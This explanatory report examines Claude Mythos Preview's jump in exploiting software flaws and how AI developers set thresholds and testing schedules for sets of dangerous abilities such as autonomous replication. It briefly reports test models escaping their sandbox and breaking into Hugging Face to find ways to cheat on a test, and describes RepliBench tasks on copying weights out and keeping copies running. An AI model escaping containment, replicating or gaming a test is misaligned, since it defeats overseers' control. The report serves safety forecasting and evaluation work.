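In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a post on Anthropic's site, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had one the next morning.

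According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an account of the model's abilities and risks, these skills help defenders find and repair flaws but could speed up attacks if the model were widely available. The company's safety policy didn't require it to hold the model back, but it chose to limit access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the program's announcement, Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage.

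Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attributed its hacking skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, the same improvements should also have raised other abilities that depend on code and reasoning, in the same release.

### How far other abilities moved

The last column of the table gives the factor by which the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose. Percentage points are a poor way to compare gains, because a model that already scores 91% can't gain 20 points. Most of the scores come from the system card. The row on exploiting flaws comes from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which reports that Anthropic ran both models on ExploitGym, a university-led benchmark of 898 known flaws.

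| Ability | Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 2.0 |
| Math proofs | USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld | 72.7% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Reproducing known software flaws | CyberGym | 67% | 83% | 2.4 |
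| Exploiting known software flaws | ExploitGym | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 |
| Biology | Virology questions with images | 48.3% | 57.4% | 1.4 |
| AI research and engineering | Writing a compiler | 65.8% | 77.2% | 1.8 |

The factors are only a rough guide, because the same gain in ability moves the odds more on some benchmarks than on others. But the gains were clearly uneven, and the odds of a correct math proof rose even more than the odds of exploiting a flaw. Three AI models, two of them Anthropic's own, graded the proofs. Also, a small change in score changes the odds a lot near 100%. Even a score of 95% would have given a factor of 26, still the largest in the table.

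Mythos Preview's abilities improved least in biology. In one trial, biologists used a model to help write a difficult laboratory protocol, and graders counted the errors that would make it fail. The average number of these errors fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, but the groups had only 10 and 12 people. Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor on one safety test. Experts found it useful for summarizing research but poor at distinguishing workable plans from unworkable ones.

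The results for AI research are similarly mixed. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. But only one of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and staff complained about its judgment and its failure to check its own work.

Anthropic also tracks general capability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company divided the earlier trend from the later one. When Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, it put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of about 13.6 points a year, which means the model's general capability was roughly five months ahead of that trend. The estimate is imprecise because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a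 model this capable.

### Finding flaws came before exploiting them

Attackers need to find a flaw in a program and then develop an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. The two skills draw on much of the same knowledge of code, but AI models acquired them at different times. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

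Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. That figure counts successful attempts, not different exploits. In the system card's version of the test, almost every success used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defenses. Mythos Preview could use four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably.

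In another test that covers both skills, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst failure each model could cause, from a simple crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). Mythos Preview was moderately better than Opus 4.6 at the two lowest tiers, where it caused two to four times as many crashes, depending on how one reads the older model's figures. It also showed a new ability by taking complete control ten times, while Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and never went higher.

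Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a real jump, but Anthropic's own index put the model five months ahead in overall capability, which is within that interval. The two indexes use different benchmarks and different earlier models, so the comparison is only approximate, but it gives little reason to think that the model's hacking ability pulled far ahead of its other abilities.

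Epoch AI could not tell how large the practical gain in finding flaws was, because no public benchmark was hard enough. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But many of these organizations had just received large amounts of free usage, so they were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount of usage.

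There is some evidence that other AI models would have found such flaws too. The developers of curl, a heavily checked program that transfers data between computers, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better at this than earlier tools. A startup, AISLE, reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, although recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it. On the other hand, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

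Epoch AI thinks the new model's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. Skill at exploiting flaws, which emerged later than skill at finding them, probably explains part of this advantage, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

The lag between finding flaws and exploiting them seems to have been months. Carlini and colleagues wrote that "a few months" before Mythos Preview, models could exploit only simple flaws, and that some months before that, they could find no significant ones. But that lag is between released models. Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since February 24, so it may already have had a model that could exploit flaws when it described Opus 4.6 as weak at exploiting them.

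The ability to exploit flaws also seems to have emerged in stages. ExploitBench, another benchmark that Cheng, Lucas and colleagues describe, divides the work of exploiting 41 browser flaws into 16 steps. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onward got further, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the next layer of defense. It gained full control using 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so with any of them under the same conditions.

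### Tests by the UK government

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. On average, it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, so the improvement looks abrupt when measured by finished attacks but moderate when measured by steps.

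These simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because they have no human defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In the first round, Mythos Preview never completed the second simulation, which was of an industrial control system. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which completed this simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten. If the conditions were the same in both rounds, the model's ability to carry out long attacks was still rising quickly late in its development. The difference between the checkpoints also explains some of the public disagreement about the model. Epoch AI points out that the earlier checkpoint was about as good at hacking as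 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so people who compared those two models saw no large improvement.

### Rivals and successors

Other companies soon had models with similar skills. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model, which it also planned to restrict. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's company network test in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the hacking trend, less than half Mythos Preview's lead.

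The results for Anthropic's next models are less uniform. The table uses figures that Epoch AI collected. The crash test is the closest available measure of how well a model finds flaws, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can complete a whole simulated attack.

| Model | Caused a crash | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 29.2% |
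| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 36.7% |

Opus 4.8 is newer than Mythos Preview but belongs to a less capable line. Mythos Preview's odds of success are about twice those of Opus 4.8 on both tests, so its lead on these tests is about the same for finding flaws as for attacking. On tests of exploit development, however, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 and only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview.

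The uneven jump in hacking ability had not recurred by late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that CyScenarioBench scores rose from 61.7% to 76.3% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, the corresponding versions with safeguards rose from 32.4% to 49.1%. The odds of success doubled on both benchmarks, rose by half in protein design, and rose almost fivefold in simulated robotics, the largest gain. The ability that improves most seems to change from release to release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, but the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models.

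### Did a general gain cross a practical threshold?

A working exploit requires many steps, and one failure can ruin the whole attempt, so a moderate gain on each step can produce a large jump in finished exploits. If an exploit took ten steps and a model's chance of getting each one right equaled its CyberGym score, Opus 4.6 would finish 1.8% of exploits (0.67¹⁰) and Mythos Preview 15.5% (0.83¹⁰). The measured ExploitGym scores were 1.7% and 17.5%. The number ten was chosen to fit these scores, and Epoch AI uses a corrected CyberGym score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which fits much less well. But the example shows that a jump in exploitation doesn't require a jump in every skill behind it.

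AISI's company network shows the same effect without any assumption about the number of steps. The large gains in math and coding also support a general cause, as does the pace of progress. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can do doubles about as fast as the length of software tasks, which METR estimates doubles every 4.2 months. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that the model fit earlier trends, given its larger size and the time since the last release, but that it crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became frightening.

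The ExploitBench results are harder to explain this way, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress and other models still stopped at the same layer of defense. That layer may be a hard step that Mythos Preview passed because it was more capable in general, or passing it may take a skill that only Mythos Preview had learned.

### Better prompting, more money or targeted training?

Better prompting and tools probably explain little of the jump in exploitation. Carlini and colleagues searched for flaws with the same simple setup they had used with earlier models, and every model in the main ExploitBench comparison had the same tools and turn limit. Older models' scores may still understate their ability. One other model reached full control on two of the 41 ExploitBench flaws when it used a company's private tools. In the system card's test of speeding up computer code, Opus 4.6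 achieved a 190-fold speedup with standard tools and a 427-fold one with experimental tools. Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold with standard tools, so on that task switching to the experimental tools improved Opus 4.6's result slightly more than switching to the new model did.

Differences in the tokens or time allowed per attempt don't explain the jump either. AISI gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same limit of 100 million tokens, and ExploitGym gave every model two hours. Results under both limits probably understate what the models can do, since Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit. Spending is a much better explanation for the surge in flaws found. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000, although the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Running Opus 4.6 on the same code with the same budget would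 show how much of the surge came from the new model, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

The public evidence can't rule out targeted training. The only direct evidence is Anthropic's statement that it did not "explicitly" train the model to hack, and ordinary coding exercises could still have happened to teach security skills. Anthropic says it tried to reduce hacking ability in particular while training Opus 4.7, so it evidently believes that training can change this ability separately from others. It doesn't say how well this worked. Similar skills in OpenAI's models don't settle the question, since OpenAI may have trained for security too. The small gain in biology doesn't settle it either, because those tests may depend more on practical judgment, which was also the model's weakness in AI research.

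Anthropic could test its explanation by scoring saved checkpoints separately on coding, finding security flaws and exploiting them, to see whether exploitation rose with general coding skill or only after particular training tasks. A stronger test would be a blocked run, as Howe recommends, that trains a smaller model on the same general coding and reasoning tasks but no security material. If the model's exploitation score still jumped as its coding improved, targeted training would not be needed to explain the result.

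## Safety thresholds: estimating when a set of dangerous abilities is complete

A model that can break into software still lacks much of what a serious attack takes. Somebody also has to pick a target, get access to it, avoid detection and recover when a step fails. If one necessary ability is missing and nobody can supply it, the attack fails, however strong the others are. Forecasting the harm therefore requires estimating when the last necessary ability will arrive.

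### From a harm to a list of abilities

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a feared outcome into tests. Evaluators first decide who might cause the harm and in what circumstances, then list the abilities this would take and set a level at which each becomes dangerous.

In Gekker and colleagues' main example, a software developer at a power company or similar site wants to attack it but has no training in hacking. The developer already has the programming skill and site knowledge the attack requires, so there is little point in testing a model for those. The tests concentrate on what the developer lacks, chiefly the ability to move from one computer to others on the same network without setting off alarms. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing both at the dangerous level and somewhat below it, so that evaluators can see when a model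 is approaching that level.

An outsider would need more help from the model, and a model acting without any human help would need even more abilities. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list capability, autonomy, access and persistence among the conditions for a model acting alone. They stress that these conditions don't apply to every case, since a person can do great harm with a model that has little autonomy. Unlike the other conditions, access isn't a skill. A company can give a model access to the internet or to its own code in an afternoon, so the set can become complete without any further training.

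### RepliBench: autonomous replication in four parts

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a more detailed breakdown in RepliBench, a benchmark for *autonomous replication*, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without permission. RepliBench divides this ability into four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, setting up the copy on new machines, and keeping it running for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups.

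The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. When only the hardest version of each task counted, that fell to nine groups. Models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating on their own, but that this could soon change if they improved in the remaining areas or had human help.

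A model can score high on each ability and still have a very low chance of completing a task that requires all of them. If attempts are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten means a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. With one attempt at each of the four areas, a model at that level would succeed in all four about once in 50,000 tries. With ten attempts at each, it would succeed in all four about 6% of the time. Whether a real system would get ten attempts depends on whether anyone notices the failures.

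These scores are 20 months old, and models have since done some difficult things on real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a hacking test had escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Escaping and breaking in would help a model replicate, but the model would still have to copy its weights and keep the copy running.

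### How developers set their thresholds

The three leading American developers have policies that link dangerous abilities to safeguards. Most of the thresholds concern one domain at a time.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known types. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new types. The third covers models that a company relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive systems, and that can pursue goals and deceive people well enough to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth concerns automated research, though Anthropic currently tests only for automated AI research. None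 of the four is specifically about hacking.

Some of these thresholds already combine several conditions. The third combines skills with access and reliance, both of which Anthropic controls. The higher weapons threshold requires help with the whole process from design to use, so excelling at one step isn't enough. The policy has no threshold for combinations of abilities from different domains, though Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must assess overall risk.

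OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open new ones, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company also listed five areas for which it was still developing threat models and tests, including long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. Several of these seem to be abilities that would make harm in the three main domains easier to carry out, rather than separate harms.

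Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, lower Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before the model reaches a critical level.

Automated AI research is the main exception to treating domains separately. Anthropic warns in its policy that it could make all the other listed threats develop very quickly. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress in overall AI capability, whether that doubling is observed or expected. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that on November 10 Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released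 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but that this was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's rate of progress and the second is about a single model.

### The arithmetic of a complete set

If a harm needs three abilities that emerge at times *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃, the bundle is complete at the latest of the three:

completion time = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃)

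The warning period runs from the first arrival to the last:

warning period = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃) − min(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃)

Suppose a forecaster thinks each of three abilities has a 70% chance of arriving by a certain date. The chance that all three will be present by then could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how their arrivals are related.

| By the date | Independent | Fully coupled | Least possible overlap |
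|---|---|---|---|
| None is present | 3% | 30% | 0% |
| Some are present, but not all | 63% | 0% | 90% |
| All three are present | 34% | 70% | 10% |
| At least one is present | 97% | 70% | 100% |

Suppose each of three dangerous abilities has a 0.7 chance of having emerged. If the abilities are independent, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, and the chance of none is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03. If they are fully coupled, so that they emerge together, the chance of all three is 0.7. It can't be higher than that, because a complete set requires each ability.

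The lower limit on the chance of having all three abilities is 10%. Each ability has a 30% chance of being missing. If no two are ever missing together, there is a 90% chance that exactly one is missing, which leaves a 10% chance that all three are present. This pattern is unlikely, but the three separate forecasts don't rule it out.

Coupling therefore makes a complete set more likely by that date and a partial set, which would serve as a warning, less likely. It also raises the chance that no ability has arrived from 3% to 30%. The effect grows with the size of the set. For five abilities at 70% each, the chance of a complete set is 17% if they are independent and 70% if they are fully coupled. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the many conditions a harm requires to argue that it is unlikely is assuming that those conditions are independent.

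Forecasts for pairs of abilities narrow the range further. Suppose the forecaster also thinks that each pair has a 60% chance of being present by the date. The chance of all three is then at most 60%, since it can't exceed the chance of any pair. It is at least 50%, because the first ability is present in 70% of futures and the second and third each accompany it in 60%, so all three must be present in at least 50%. The three pair forecasts reduce the range from 10–70% to 50–60%.

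Coupling also determines how long the warning lasts. Suppose each of three abilities is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next three years. If they are independent, the first arrives after 9 months on average and the last after 27, which gives an average warning of 18 months. The chance of less than six months' warning is about 7%. If they are fully coupled, all three arrive together without warning, after 18 months on average.

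There may also be several ways to cause a harm, each needing a different bundle of abilities. The harm becomes possible as soon as any one bundle is complete. If two independent bundles each have a 34% chance of being complete, there is a 57% chance that at least one is. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking a necessary step reduces the risk from one pathway but not necessarily from the others.

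### Will danger come suddenly?

Some people expect danger to arrive suddenly even if AI improves gradually. A small gain can turn an ability that usually fails into one that usually works. If persuasion, hacking, biology and AI research all depend on general intelligence, and all become dangerous at around the level of the best humans, they might reach that level at about the same time. And developers may not be testing for some of the abilities that matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists, as a limitation of its sabotage risk assessment, the possibility that relevant abilities will change suddenly with scale.

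The best reply is that arriving suddenly and arriving together are different things. Three abilities can each appear within a week and still be a year apart. Gradual progress doesn't always produce a very sharp threshold either. Chess is a popular example of sudden change, with engines gaining about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale. By the Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

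1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A chess engine has to gain about 760 Elo points to go from scoring 10% against a particular grandmaster to scoring 90%, which takes 15 years at about 50 points a year. Success rates rise faster on tasks in which many steps must all succeed, such as writing a working exploit, but they still rise at different times for different tasks unless the tasks are about equally hard.

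If automated research doubles the speed of AI progress, lags between related abilities that are caused by differences in difficulty should shrink by about half. Anthropic expects its own progress to reach that speed. The lags we have measured so far would then overstate how much warning to expect.

### Will uneven progress give enough warning?

Others expect the abilities to arrive at different times, so that the first ones serve as a warning. They can point to Claude Mythos Preview, which improved greatly at hacking but much less in biology. CSIS expects this unevenness to continue because hacking takes place entirely on computers and developers can easily check whether code works, while biology also requires materials and laboratory work. If hacking arrives first, for example, researchers can study it, defenders can repair software, and governments can prepare before the other dangerous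 abilities arrive.

While the last ability in a dangerous set is missing, the abilities that emerged early keep improving. If the last ability takes two years longer than the others, and the length of tasks that models can do in the other areas doubles every four months, that length will have grown 64-fold by the time the set is complete. The resulting system would be much stronger than if all the abilities had crossed their thresholds together. Defenders also have those two years to prepare, so whether the delay helps depends on how well they use it.

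Companies also have to notice the warning. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This problem is likely to recur if companies monitor only the models they believe are capable, because they won't be monitoring the models they underestimate and so can't catch the mistake.

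Finally, an early warning helps only if someone acts on it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy promises delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, though it may still choose to pause at other times. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company pauses, the least careful ones could set the pace. Even if that is right, it makes an early warning less valuable, because the company that sees the warning may decide it can't slow down.

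### Can people or tools supply the missing ability?

A third view is that it is a mistake to wait for one model to have every ability, because people, money and other software can supply the missing ones. CSIS compares the abilities to rungs on a ladder, where an expert, a criminal group or a government starts with some and AI adds others. The set is complete when the actor and the model together have every ability, which will happen earlier for a government laboratory than for a novice.

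Supplying an ability from outside shortens the list in the calculation. The table uses the same 70% forecasts as before.

| Abilities the actor already has | Chance the rest arrive, if independent | If fully coupled | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 70% | 10% to 70% |
| One | 49% | 70% | 40% to 70% |
| Two | 70% | 70% | 70% |

For an actor who lacks only one ability, the date that matters is when a model gains that ability, whether or not the abilities emerge together. This actor doesn't have to wait for the model to have the complete set, so that wait provides no warning period. A single forecast for "AI-enabled attacks" therefore combines actors who would become able to attack at very different times.

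The best reply is that outside help is often hard to get or to combine with the model's work. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol with a leading model as with the internet alone. But a 153-person trial of models from mid-2025 found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of laboratory steps, so better instructions evidently didn't give them practical skill. In another study, researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of nearly 300 designs worked, but this required experts, specially trained models and a well-equipped laboratory.

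These results are stronger evidence against a novice succeeding than against a well-equipped group succeeding, and the trial did not test models released since. The results do show that testers have to measure what a person and a model achieve together. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without the model. This would also show which ability each still lacks, and therefore which obstacle is worth protecting.

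### Safety buffers

A *safety buffer* is a gap between the level that triggers an alarm and the level that is dangerous. Google DeepMind's tracked levels create such a gap, and the company had already said that it applied safeguards before models reached its critical levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anthropic's first policy called for an alarm while a model would still need a sixfold increase in scale to become dangerous.

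A buffer is most valuable when abilities share a cause and emerge together, because any warning then has to come from weaker versions of the same abilities. If the shared cause grows steadily, a buffer on one ability can protect against the whole set. If one ability always emerges first, its arrival gives early warning of the set, and developers can concentrate their buffers on the later ones. If the order varies, every ability needs its own buffer, because any of them could be the last to emerge.

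It is hard to know how wide the buffer is. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) records that by October 2024 it had found its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold gap, and that it could not confidently predict the gap with its methods. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

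Even an accurate buffer runs out sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which computing power and training efficiency each improve threefold a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If the rate of progress doubles, effective scale grows 81-fold a year and the same buffer lasts about five months. A company that needs eight months to build its safeguards would have enough time at the first rate but not the second.

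Outside reviewers can also disagree with a company about whether its models have already crossed a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A buffer allows for some disagreement of this kind, because noticing an early warning a little late is less serious than noticing the danger itself late.

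### Testing intervals

Regular testing can catch a staggered set while it is still incomplete, provided that the tests are close enough together. If the lag from the first ability to the last is shorter than the interval between tests, and arrival times are unrelated to the test schedule, the chance that a test falls within the warning period is

lag / testing interval

If the last ability emerges three months after the first and tests run every six months, there is a 50% chance that a test will detect some of the abilities before all of them have emerged. Otherwise, the first test to detect any of them will detect them all.

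To be sure of having time to respond, a developer needs a shorter interval:

testing interval ≤ shortest likely lag − time needed to prepare safeguards

If the last ability always emerges six months after the first and safeguards take four months, testing every two months is enough. If the lag varies between two months and a year, even continuous testing can't guarantee four months to prepare. For coupled abilities, the lag is zero, so no testing interval is short enough without a buffer. When the order varies, each round of tests has to cover every ability in the set, because testing only the ability that emerged first last time could miss the start of the warning period.

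Anthropic originally tested every three months and extended the interval to six in October 2024, partly to avoid rushed tests that would understate what models could do. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. Tying analysis to new models makes sense because abilities change from one model to the next.

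OpenAI's Astra model shows how little time a developer can have between first suspecting a dangerous ability and releasing the model. On August 7, after several days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later, and OpenAI released the model two days after that with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). It had time to add them because it tested Astra during development. If it had waited until release day to test, it would have had to choose between delaying the release and using weaker safeguards.

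OpenAI has since moved toward checking models continuously. Constantin reports that its new monitoring checks every token for signs of dangerous activity, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% more computation. OpenAI requires it for all models above a certain capability during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behavior. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should also be required before any such run on a leading model continues. Although monitoring can catch a model using an unexpected ability, it can't show that the model lacks an ability it hasn't yet used.

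### Precursor tests

A test for a precursor could give warning even when all the abilities emerge together. Howe's forecasts worked in small networks, but for most dangerous abilities nobody knows which internal structure to look for. Developers therefore have to test models on easier tasks instead.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains why evaluators use such tasks. For each dangerous ability, evaluators describe the hardest and most realistic test they could run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. This test may be too expensive to run often, so they then design cheaper tests of things a model must be able to do to pass it. A model that fails one of these probably can't pass the harder test.

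Failing a quick test for a prerequisite skill can suggest that a model lacks the dangerous ability, but passing it doesn't show that the ability is near, just as a previous-token head didn't always lead to induction. The test must also measure a skill that the dangerous task really requires. If the task has a shortcut, as some of Liu and colleagues' composite tasks did, a model may fail the test and still be able to do the task.

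If the lag between a precursor and the full set of abilities is fixed, developers can use the precursor to help estimate when the set will be complete. If the order is stable but the lag varies, they can use it to decide when to start running the expensive tests. If the order of the abilities varies, a precursor that they all share is still useful, but a precursor of only one ability can't be used to predict the others.

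The same limit applies to using one dangerous ability as a warning of another. Karnofsky left some abilities off the list because another seemed a good early sign of them, and chose automated AI research to stand for automated research in many fields. Automated AI research would have been a poor early sign of hacking ability, which Karnofsky listed separately. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, seven months before the company decided that its threshold for automated AI research had been crossed.
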